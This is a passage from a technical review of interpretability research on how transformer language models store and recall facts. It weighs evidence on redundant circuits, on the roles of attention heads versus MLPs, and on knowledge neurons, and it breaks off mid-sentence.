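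In a further test, at least one layer had to pass information about the subject to later tokens in 50.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 80.6% of its alternative ones. About 15% of all paths needed this transfer as early as layer 0, which the researchers had not expected, since the model should not have worked out the answer by then. The model therefore doesn't always recall a fact by building a complete record at the subject and then copying from it.

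### How much redundancy the paths show

Hochman and colleagues conclude that it is "simplistic and misleading" to think of facts as stored in specific MLP layers. Their results are strong evidence against storage in a single layer, because most paths require several layers, but weaker evidence against Meng and colleagues' version of the localized-memory view, in which a fact's effect builds up over a band of MLP layers. The researchers did not test a layer's MLP separately from its attention heads, so a path of five layers might depend entirely on five MLPs. The primary paths also end in the early-to-middle layers, roughly where subject enrichment should happen.

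The alternative paths are the more serious challenge, but a model can have two paths to a fact without storing two copies of it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six layers adds one unit of support for "German" and the model needs three units to give that answer. Locking first succeeds after layer 3, so the primary path is layers 1, 2 and 3. Without that limit, the search jumps as far ahead as it can and returns layers 4, 5 and 6. These two paths share no layers, and any three of the six layers would work, so there are 20 minimal paths. Yet the model has only one store of support, spread evenly over six layers and larger than it needs.

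How closely this resembles a real model is unknown, but it would explain why removing the limit produces deeper paths. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on what the experimenters put in the skipped layers. When they used the subject's own most recent state from the path rather than another person's, the average alternative path in LLaMA ended at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93. Its average length hardly changed, from 9.47 to 8.99. The amount of processing a fact needs therefore seems to vary less than where that processing happens.

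The greedy search probably misses many paths, so Hochman and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound. They also say it is unclear whether the model uses the deeper layers this way in an ordinary run. The alternative paths could be leftovers from training that work only when an experimenter forces the subject through them.

### Repair after ablation

Researchers have also found evidence of redundancy by damaging models. Hochman and colleagues recount that earlier researchers had found backup heads in the John-and-Mary circuit. These do the same job as the main heads that copy the name, but only when the main route is disrupted.

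*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar effect between layers during factual recall. When experimenters ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might therefore produce backup components. Most ablations affected only a few later layers.

Self-repair is another reason why removing parts one at a time can understate their importance, but it does not have to come from a second source of the fact. *The Hydra Effect* also describes late MLP layers that lower the score of the leading answer. If an ablation weakens that answer, these layers may suppress it less, which would restore part of its score without any backup recalling the fact.

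### Circuits with few edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that redundancy is a normal feature of models, not just a response to damage. They challenge the functional anisotropy hypothesis, their name for the usually unstated assumption that a model performs each task through a unique or nearly unique mechanism.

They searched for sheaves. A sheaf is a subgraph that contributes to the full model's behaviour and can also perform the task alone, with every other edge set to zero. The second requirement is close to the standalone test that Yao and colleagues used for knowledge circuits. The search gives each edge e an adjustable score l_e and trains these scores to minimize

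L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards using few edges. The third favors a sheaf whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The fourth is new, and it penalizes edges that an earlier search has already selected:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_(e∈R) σ(l_e)

Here E is the set of all edges, R is the set of edges already selected, and σ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the edge is more likely to stay. The λ values control how much each term counts.

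On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, this produced two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different starting points gave an overlap of 18.5%.

The sheaves differ much less in their components, since 64.2% of the nodes that appear in either sheaf appear in both. An MLP's weights belong to the node, so two sheaves with different connections can still use the same MLP memory.

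The two sheaves also do not behave like spare copies of each other. When Chen and colleagues removed the first sheaf's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second sheaf were an independent route already at work in the intact model, one would expect it to still perform the task. Either the shared edges are vital to both sheaves, or edges still in the model interfere.

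Some evidence suggests that the shared edges are vital. Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches with the penalty, and the resulting sheaves averaged 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all of them, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one, but those 11 edges alone scored over 90%. This suggests that the 20 sheaves have most of the task in common, even though they look almost unrelated when compared by edge overlap.

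### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues extracted a chain of three edges from the 11 shared ones, and this chain alone scored 86.7%. It runs from the input to the MLP in layer 0, then to head L10H7, then to the output.

They tested whether the full model depends on the chain by cutting the chain's three edges. Cutting any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two or all three lowered it to about 31%. One cut breaks the chain, so a second should have made no difference if the edges worked only through that chain. The edges must also belong to other routes, which can compensate for one missing edge but not two.

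These figures support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that no single edge is indispensable. Their case against a core made up of all three edges is weaker. A new search that excluded all three found no sheaf that scored above 80% on the full task. It found good ones only after they split the prompts by the order of the names.

Splitting the prompts makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in the sentence in one group and always the second in the other, so a sheaf could succeed by picking a name by position, without detecting which name the sentence repeats. That rule would fail on half of the mixed prompts. The sheaves that worked without the core may have solved only this simpler problem.

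None of the tasks tests recall of facts about named entities. Besides the John-and-Mary sentences, they cover six kinds of grammatical agreement and the completion of Python documentation. The task closest to factual recall is choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing", because the link between Margaret and women has to come from the model's weights. The two sheaves for that task scored 96.0% and 95.3% and overlapped by 6.2%. This suggests that learned associations can also have largely different circuits, but choosing between two pronouns is much easier than naming one city or language out of many.

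### Why several circuits can fit

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that low-overlap circuits exist under certain conditions. The proof assumes that each part of a circuit makes a roughly fixed contribution to the output and that these contributions add up. Two different sets of parts can then have almost the same total, just as 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 both make 9.

The proof divides the possible outputs into bins of width δ and compares the number of bins with the number of circuits. Suppose there are E removable parts and a circuit keeps s of them. If no part changes any output by more than B, and there are D outputs across all the prompts, then two circuits must share a bin whenever

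C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

The left side is the number of ways to choose s parts from E, and the right side is the maximum number of bins. When circuits outnumber bins by a large enough margin, at least one bin contains two circuits with little overlap. If the right answer scores higher than the alternatives by more than the possible error, small differences within the bin don't change which answer scores highest.

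The proof depends on demanding conditions. It assumes that each component's contribution stays fixed, which is unlikely when a search removes over 95% of a model's edges, since the inputs to the remaining components change too. The counting shows only that two circuits match each other, and it is a separate assumption that both match the full model. The circuits must also outnumber the bins, and the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof counts each head and each MLP as one part, which gives 156 parts in GPT-2 small and at most 2^156 circuits. With two bins per output and one output per prompt, 156 prompts would be too many. Counting edges, as in the experiments, would raise that limit. The proof gives a plausible reason for non-uniqueness, but it does not establish that a language model has several circuits for a given fact.

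In a very small network, researchers can check every circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to test whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that the usual criteria pick out exactly one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right output, and they could interpret each one as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

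Méloux and colleagues did not require the 85 circuits to be minimal, so some may differ only in connections that have little effect. But they report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Language models are far larger, which suggests more alternative explanations, but they also have far more to learn. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to a total of four. A model that has to fit millions of facts into its weights may have less room for alternatives than a network that learns only XOR. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to transformers, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to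 disappear at scale should show why.

They also ask whether uniqueness matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that does so reliably. But uniqueness matters a great deal for locating a fact, because two equally good circuits may place it in different weights.

### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Two circuits can look different because the search is unstable, because several subgraphs represent the same computation equally well, or because the model really has separate routes. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, set out to test whether different-looking circuits work differently. (Jingcheng Niu is also an author of *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.)

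Five Pythia models performed a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, the model should predict D. ACDC was run three times per model in each of five conditions, which covered rare, common and intermediate words and a mixture, giving 75 circuits in total. In Pythia-1.4b, the average edge overlap was 36.6% between circuits for different word frequencies and only 38.5% between circuits for the same frequency, so most of the variation came from the search itself.

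The researchers then tested whether the differences affected behaviour:

- **Transferring edges.** They took the edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition and added them to the core shared by all five. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the original condition and by 73.3 points on the others.
- **Running a shared core.** They kept only edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In all but the smallest model, these edges recovered at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between the core common to all five and the full circuit.
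- **Swapping internal states.** They replaced the state at the last position with one from a prompt that used words of a different frequency. In the same four models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as with words of the same frequency.

Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization because the circuits look specialized but do not behave that way. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorized table, depending on a cue. Using the table resembles how a model recalls a fact from its weights. In the six models used for the test, ablating attention heads in the upper three layers impaired copying, while ablating the MLPs in those layers impaired recall from the table.

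The tests did distinguish between the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the word frequency result more convincing, because the same procedure would probably have revealed separate mechanisms if they existed.

The reply does not fully answer Chen and colleagues. Makou and colleagues never penalized overlap, so their circuits overlapped by far more than 4.1%. They also studied copying and, in less depth, subject–verb agreement, but not facts. Still, the shared core they found resembles the 11 edges that scored over 90% in Chen and colleagues' own experiment. Makou and colleagues add that they cannot tell from their results whether a model contains truly separate routes, and that finding out would require targeted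 ablation of several circuits.

### Circuits that disagree

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes the idea that differently shaped circuits are interchangeable. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would reach the same explanation of a model, as they would need to if a company filed a circuit as documentation under the EU's AI Act. Mahale applied 15,840 combinations of published search settings to the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit.

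The median pair of circuits had a 4% edge overlap. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Mahale corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement, p_o, is 0.603, and the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated, p_e, is 0.597, so kappa is only about 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so they cannot all be versions of one mechanism.

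But many of these circuits hardly worked. About a third had only ten edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was around 51%, close to chance. The kappa between two circuits that perform at chance will be near zero whatever mechanism the full model uses.

Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits, but it means something different there. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on about 92% of prompts, so a low kappa shows that their few errors fell on different prompts. This could happen if each circuit had lost a different minor part of the same mechanism. Mahale did not transfer edges between circuits or swap their internal states, which would have been a more direct test.

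The study also found that circuits for the same behaviour can locate it in different layers, which is more troubling for anyone who uses circuits to find where a computation happens. Depending on the settings, the behaviour appeared mainly in early layers in 47.9% of the circuits and mainly in late layers in 43.6%. Larger circuits tended to point to early layers and smaller ones to late layers, so circuit size explains much of the disagreement. But even among circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs pointed to different parts of the model, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

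## Whether attention heads store facts or only move them

To answer "French", a model needs attention heads to carry information from "France" to the end of the prompt. On the localized-memory view, the heads carry what the MLPs have already retrieved. In 2026, Garcia and colleagues still described the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that MLPs are a place where models store facts. On the circuit view, some heads turn the subject into its attribute themselves. Yao and colleagues interpreted the mover head L14H7 this way, partly because its output already contained "French".

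### How a head could hold two facts

A head's matrix W_OV is the product of two smaller matrices. The value matrix compresses the state at the attended position into a short vector, and the output matrix expands that vector into what the head adds to the residual stream.

Suppose the stream has only four dimensions, which stand for "France", "Spain", "French" and "Spanish". A head can hold two facts if its value matrix turns France into (1, 0) and Spain into (0, 1), and its output matrix turns (1, 0) into "French" and (0, 1) into "Spanish". With vectors written as rows, the product is

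W_OV = k_Franceᵀ v_French + k_Spainᵀ v_Spanish

This is a Hebbian memory like the ones that theorists have built in MLPs, with one term per fact. A head that only copies languages would have v_French and v_Spanish in place of the two keys. The two heads respond to different states:

| State at the country's position | Storing head adds | Copying head adds |
|---|---|---|
| France, not enriched (1, 0, 0, 0) | French | nothing |
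| Spain, not enriched (0, 1, 0, 0) | Spanish | nothing |
| France, after an MLP added "French" (1, 0, 1, 0) | French | French |
| Spain, after an MLP added "Spanish" (0, 1, 0, 1) | Spanish | Spanish |

The heads in the last two rows have the same output, and ablating either would do the same damage. Real mover heads are usually in this situation, because the early layers enrich the subject before the heads attend to it. Ablations and logit-lens readings of mover heads therefore cannot show whether those heads store anything.

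The example also leaves out the relation. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, shows how one head can handle two relations without changing where it attends. In Wong's small database, Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. The head gives equal weight to the name and the relation, and its matrix assigns these scores:

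| Token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

For "Bernard lives in", the two rows average to 1 for Malaysia and 2 for Singapore, so the head outputs Singapore. It gets all six facts right, including both of Astrid's, although her row contains only zeros. Her answers come entirely from the relation's row, which the other two people's rows are large enough to override. So even when a fact can only be stored in a head's weights, it need not have its own entry there.

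### What the theory allows

Earlier theoretical work had shown that attention can memorize. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) proves that an attention layer with H heads can memorize a number of examples proportional to H, within limits set by the context length and the size of each head. In *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024), the accuracy of an attention-only model rose linearly with its parameter count, but the accuracy of a model with an MLP did not.

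Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, applied this kind of analysis to knowledge triples. In their task, a subject and a relation appear among meaningless tokens, and a one-layer transformer has to give the answer. They prove that it can do so perfectly with either of two designs:

- **Facts in attention.** W_OV maps each subject to the sum of all its answers and each relation to the sum of all its answers. France supports "French", "Paris" and "euro", while "official language" supports "French", "Spanish" and "Japanese". Only "French" gets support from both.
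- **Facts in the MLP.** The heads find the subject and the relation and pass on the sum of their vectors. The MLP maps that sum to the answer.

The two models give identical answers, although attention heads store all the facts in one and none in the other. The design that stores facts in the heads closely resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia.

For S subjects, R relations and at most D different answers per relation, the size requirements are, up to logarithmic factors:

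| Design | Heads × head size | Stream width d | MLP neurons × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in attention | at least S + R | at least the larger of R and D | no MLP needed |
| Facts in the MLP | at least S + R | no comparable requirement | at least S · R |

The attention design needs many parameters when a relation has many possible answers. For example, 200 countries and 10 relations give 2,000 facts, and the capital relation alone has 200 possible answers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the attention design needs about 210 × 200 = 42,000 attention parameters, while the MLP design needs about 2,000 MLP parameters plus enough attention to find the right words. The attention design needs a wide residual stream because the vector for "capital" must include all 200 cities. Another attention design might do better, but this one suits relations with few answers, such as continents, more than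 relations like capitals.

Nichani and colleagues also trained small models of this type on 32 subjects and 32 relations, with 8 answers per relation. They could shrink the MLP and enlarge the attention layer, or do the reverse, and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as the attention layer stayed large enough to filter out the meaningless tokens. So training can find solutions that rely on either component, at least when each relation has only 8 answers.

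These proofs keep the token embeddings random. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, let the model learn them, which makes the embeddings a third place to store facts. In their construction, each subject's embedding is divided into blocks that each contain the answer for one relation, and a small MLP selects the block for the relation in the prompt. The embedding width only has to grow with R log N for N subjects and R relations, but the total parameter count is similar because the facts have moved into the embedding table.

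They also give a version without any MLP, in which each of R heads selects the block for one relation. These heads store no facts, so finding that a model still recalls facts without its MLPs would not prove that its heads store them.

Training produced solutions of this kind. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, models with learned embeddings memorized all the facts at a width of 128, while models with fixed random embeddings needed a width of 512. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze a trained model, invented new facts, and rewrote only the subject embeddings to encode the new answers. The old MLP answered many of the new questions without retraining, which it could not have done if it were a lookup table for the old facts.

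Like the constructions of fact-storing MLPs, these proofs show that attention heads have enough capacity to store facts, but finding out what pre-training produces takes evidence from trained models. The proofs also support incompatible divisions of labour between attention and MLPs. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) instead assumed that a fixed MLP stores every fact, and found that attention often needed only eight training sequences to learn how to retrieve them.

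### What trained heads contain

One approach is to train a model while keeping some of its weights at their random starting values. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, training small Llama-type models on 262,144 random key-value pairs.

| Weights kept random | Accuracy | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.98 |
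| MLPs | 19% | 1.13 |
| Queries and keys, which determine where heads attend | 69% | 2.25 |

Fixing the MLPs lowered accuracy by far the most. It also removed half of the trainable parameters, but each remaining one stored less, so having fewer trainable parameters does not explain the whole drop. An accuracy of 19% still means about 50,000 memorized pairs, which the model must have stored in its attention weights or its embeddings. Fixing the queries and keys removed only 8% of the trainable parameters but lowered accuracy by 31 points. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs are responsible for memorization but work with attention.

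For pre-trained models, the most direct evidence comes from the heads' weights. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, computed

M = E · W_OV · U

for each head, where E contains the token embeddings and U is the unembedding matrix. The entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France". They counted a head as implementing a relation if the right answer was among the top 10 tokens (25 in Llama models) for at least 15% of the subjects.

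They then removed the heads that scored highest for a relation, up to 150 in most models. In Pythia 12B, this reduced accuracy from 97% to 0% on capitals and from 100% to 8% on official languages, while accuracy on unrelated tasks stayed at about 90%. Removing the same number of random heads instead left accuracy at 95% on capitals and 96% on official languages.

This is better evidence for storage than ablation alone because M uses the embedding of "France" before any MLP has enriched it, as in the first row of the toy table. But M is a product of three matrices, and the link between France and Paris could be stored in any of them. If the embedding of "France" already contains a component for "Paris", as in Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, a head that only selects capitals would score just as well.

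Embeddings in real models contain some factual information. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pre-trained models to predict facts from the state at the subject's last token. For people, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer (1 if it always comes first) was 0.44 for the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually between 50% and 80% of the way through the network. Some of the 0.44 could come from guessing common answers, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. Still, the heads that Elhelo and Geva found may be extracting facts from the embeddings rather than supplying them. Their method also covers the early layers poorly, where Qwen models seem to depend most on attention.

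### Seventeen models compared

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues tested whether the early MLP site found in GPT models also exists in newer families. They studied 17 GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models were further-trained versions of Qwen and LLaMA models. For each experiment, they used 100 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly, and they looked at the last token of the subject.

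They ran three tests:

1. **Restoration.** They used causal tracing to restore the clean output of one attention or MLP layer.
2. **Severing.** They repeated Meng and colleagues' test of freezing MLP or attention outputs at their corrupted values, and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.
3. **Knockout.** They set the attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers, then measured subject enrichment by the share of related words among the top 50 tokens, this time also counting words that were only close in meaning.

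In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs mattered most in all three tests. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on them, restoring early attention layers had a large effect, and knocking those layers out removed many of the related words. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention.

Some models did not fit the division between families. In GPT-2 Large, early attention also contributed under restoration. Knocking out early attention in LLaMA-3.2-3B removed many related words, although restoring it had shown no clear effect. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. No single design feature explained the difference between families. LLaMA and Qwen models use the same form of attention and have vocabularies of similar size, and neither MLP width nor the number of heads predicted where the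 effects were concentrated.

### The severing result

The severing test contradicts the conclusion that attention heads store facts. The figures below show how much of the restoration effect disappeared when Choe and colleagues severed the layers where it was strongest.

| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |
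| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |

By this test, the Qwen model depended on its MLPs about ten times as much as on its attention layers. It depended less on attention than GPT-2 XL did, even though GPT-2 XL is the model that supposedly stores its facts in MLPs.

Choe and colleagues explain that when one attention route is blocked, information can reach a token by others, whereas severing an MLP interrupts the flow directly. They consider severing too weak a test for attention and rely on the knockout instead. Alternative routes probably exist, but GPT-2 XL has them too, and severing its attention had a larger effect. The explanation also weakens the case that attention stores facts, because if a fact can bypass the attention layer where the effect is most concentrated, that layer is not its only store.

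Another explanation fits the results of all three tests. Early heads in Qwen might gather the parts of the subject's name at its last token, and the MLPs might then retrieve facts about the subject. Restoring early attention would give the MLPs a clean name. Severing attention would have little effect when the restored state already contains the whole name, but severing the MLPs would prevent retrieval. Knocking out five early attention layers would keep information about "Space" from reaching "Needle", so few words related to the landmark would appear.

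Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration experiment on 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens, which left no name to assemble. The two small Qwen-based models still showed stronger early attention effects than GPT-2 XL or LLaMA-3.2-1B, so name assembly cannot be the whole explanation.

The control still does not show that attention stores facts. When the subject is one token, everything before it is identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so the attention outputs can differ only because of the subject's own embedding. A head that attends to its own position and adds a second copy of the name would produce such a difference, and restoring its output would undo some of the noise without supplying any fact. Severing or knockout results might have helped distinguish copying the name from supplying a fact, but Choe and colleagues report none for these prompts. Early attention clearly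 matters for recall in Qwen models, but given the severing result, it more likely prepares the subject for the MLPs than stores most of the facts.

### Swapping weights

All three tests change activations. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests cannot separate storage from transport, because replacing an activation also overwrites what earlier components contributed to it. They replace weights instead, fine-tuning a model on new facts and then running the original model with selected weights from the fine-tuned one at selected token positions. If the original model now outputs one of the new facts, the inserted weights are enough to supply what it lacked.

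The experiments used four models and 1,000 invented facts about which actors star together in a film. Inserting all the fine-tuned weights at two places, the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Inserting them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases, one of the two places was enough.

To find out which weights mattered at the last token, Nief and colleagues transferred weights from a model that had learned the test facts to one that had learned the same kind of sentence but not those facts. In Gemma and Llama 3, transferring the MLPs and the attention output matrices worked nearly as well as transferring the MLPs and all the attention weights. The query, key and value matrices could therefore come from the model that had not learned the facts. Transferring the MLPs without the output matrices worked noticeably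 worse.

So the weights that determine where a head attends and what it reads were generic, while its output matrix had learned something specific to the facts. Nief and colleagues think the output matrix triggers recall in the MLPs of the final layers. If they are right, the heads do more than move information, but they do not store the complete fact. The result applies to facts added by fine-tuning, which may be stored in different weights from facts learned in pre-training. Recall at the last token was also much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

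A similar experiment could settle the question for Qwen. Researchers would continue pre-training two copies of a partly trained model on texts that differ only in the attributes of certain single-token subjects. For example, one copy's texts would say Astrid was born in Singapore, and the other's would say Malaysia. The researchers would then run the first copy with the second's early attention weights at the subject and, in separate runs, with the second's MLP weights or embeddings. If the attention weights alone changed the answer to "Malaysia", early attention would store the fact. If the MLP weights alone changed it, attention would only be moving or preparing information. If the answer changed only when both were swapped, the two would store the fact jointly. Facts that were the same in both copies would serve as a control, since a swap that damaged those would show only that the two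 copies' weights were incompatible.

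## Whether located neurons and layers hold the fact itself

Most claims about where a model stores facts rest on a simpler test than weight swapping. A researcher removes or restores a component and, if the answer changes, concludes that the component holds the fact. But when a model answers "French" to a question about the language of France, the answer also depends on components that process English or promote names of languages in general. A component that holds the fact should behave differently for France and Spain, and similarly for different wordings of the same question. Many of the neurons and layers researchers have located fail one of these checks.

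### Neurons for grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) took the search that Dai and colleagues had used to find knowledge neurons in BERT and applied it to grammar. In a sentence such as "Carl cures those horses", the plural noun requires "those" rather than "that". The researchers collected 283 pairs of a determiner and a noun, put each pair into 1,000 sentences, and searched for neurons that raised the probability of the right determiner.

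One neuron appeared in the results for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and another appeared for every pair with "these" or "those". Zeroing the second neuron made words such as "two" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, even though that word can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, a looser pattern than a rule of grammar.

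To compare grammar with facts, they measured how similar the neurons' scores were from prompt to prompt. They scaled each prompt's list of scores to length one, stacked the n lists in a matrix, and took its largest singular value, σ₁:

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

The measure is 1 if every prompt gives the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. On their conference poster, Niu and colleagues list values of 0.55 to 0.67 for six tests of determiners and 0.26 to 0.68 for six factual relations. By this measure, grammar was at least as localized as facts. The neurons for both were mostly in the top layers.

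The same search also succeeds for grammatical patterns, so its success on a fact is weaker evidence that the located neurons or layers store that fact. MLPs could still store facts, since a key-value memory could hold grammatical patterns as well.

The stronger evidence against the knowledge neuron account is that zeroing the neurons rarely changed the model's choices. It changed some probabilities severalfold but reversed at most 5.2% of the choices between determiners. In an earlier evaluation cited by Niu and colleagues, Dai and colleagues' method for editing facts produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of edits across two models and two datasets. Niu and colleagues conclude that information is concentrated in these neurons, but the rest of the model still determines the final choice.

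They also ran causal traces on grammatical sentences and could no longer distinguish the early MLP site from the late attention site. The two sites were also indistinguishable in many traces of individual facts. The two-stage account that Meng and colleagues drew from averaged traces may therefore not describe every fact.

### Symmetry and synonyms

If a located component holds a fact, changing it should change whatever follows from the fact. Niu and colleagues tested this on edits made with ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues used to write new facts into a single MLP layer. They added two requirements to the usual tests:

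- Symmetry: if an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada".
- Synonymy: if an edit changes who treats a toothache, it should also change who treats tooth pain.

GPT-2 XL failed both the symmetry and synonymy tests in the published examples. After the first edit, it gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, 96% to 100% of edits succeeded on the edited statement, but scores for symmetry and synonymy were much lower. Edits to grammar were just as narrow. Changing the verb after "the authors" from "are" to "is" did not affect the verb after "the pilots".

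Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They recommend studying whole circuits instead, although they call the methods for finding circuits ad hoc.

The symmetry result is weaker evidence against MLP storage than it looks. In the memory that Meng and colleagues describe, the subject supplies the key. Editing the entry for Canada changes what the model retrieves for "Canada" but leaves the entry for Rome unchanged, so the localized-memory view predicts that the edit will fail a symmetry test. Calderon and colleagues found that unedited models also often know a fact in only one direction. Requiring symmetry would therefore exclude much of what these models learned in pre-training from counting as knowledge, wherever they store it.

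The dispute is therefore partly about the word "knowledge". Niu and colleagues use it in a philosophical sense, where someone who knows a fact also accepts its obvious equivalents. The localized-memory view requires only a stored association between a subject and an answer, which can work in one direction only and depend on wording. The results do rule out the stronger idea that each fact has a single entry that the model uses however the question is asked.

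### Neurons that follow the wording

Dai and colleagues' filter kept only neurons that scored highly on many wordings of the same fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, checked how much the wordings have in common without this filter. They found the top neurons for each wording separately and computed a consistency score:

CS = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

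Suppose three wordings of the French example give the neurons {a, b, c}, {a, d} and {e, f}. Only one of the six distinct neurons, a, appears more than once, so the score is 1/6, or about 0.17.

The experiments used three methods of finding neurons. With a fixed threshold, all three classed a fact as inconsistent in 42% of cases for GPT-2, 55% for LLaMA2-7b and 77% for LLaMA3-8b. A threshold fitted to the data gave 53%, 70% and 70%, so the apparent trend towards less consistency in newer models depends partly on the cutoff. The raw scores were low even for facts classed as consistent, which averaged 0.16 to 0.25 at the fixed threshold, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for inconsistent facts.

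The researchers then erased neurons by setting their MLP weights to zero. These are the results for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, where higher is better in every column but the last:

| Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
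| High and stable scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons found for one wording of a fact almost never affected the other wordings. Erasing all the neurons found for any wording did affect them, but it also badly damaged the model.

Chen, Cao and colleagues propose replacing "knowledge localization" with "query localization", the idea that neurons are tied to a query rather than to a fact, and that attention selects which neurons respond. To test the role of attention, they suppressed the positions that attention heads attended to most. The neurons for that query became less active, while neurons for other wordings barely changed. Some drop is unsurprising because attention supplies part of every MLP's input, but a drop this selective supports the idea that attention helps choose the neurons.

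The last row of the table partly supports the case for knowledge neurons. For that row, the researchers scored each neuron by its average importance across wordings, minus a penalty for how much its importance varied. The effect of erasing the highest-scoring neurons carried over fairly well to other wordings, with little damage elsewhere. So some neurons do contribute to recalling a fact across its wordings, even when the top neurons for each wording mostly differ. Chen, Cao and colleagues themselves regard neurons as a useful unit of study. But the success score on the original wording was only about a third in every row, which suggests none of these sets of neurons holds most of what the model needs.

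If an MLP layer stores facts as overlapping patterns across all its neurons, two wordings could activate slightly different patterns and still retrieve the same fact. The top few neurons would then differ between wordings even though the stored fact is the same. These results are therefore strong evidence against dedicated neurons but much weaker evidence against a layer-wide memory.

### Layers that move with the wording

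Layer-wide memories have a similar problem. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, present a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, and used it to run causal traces on GPT-2 XL with several wordings of one fact. The answer each time was "Paris", but the most important layer changed:

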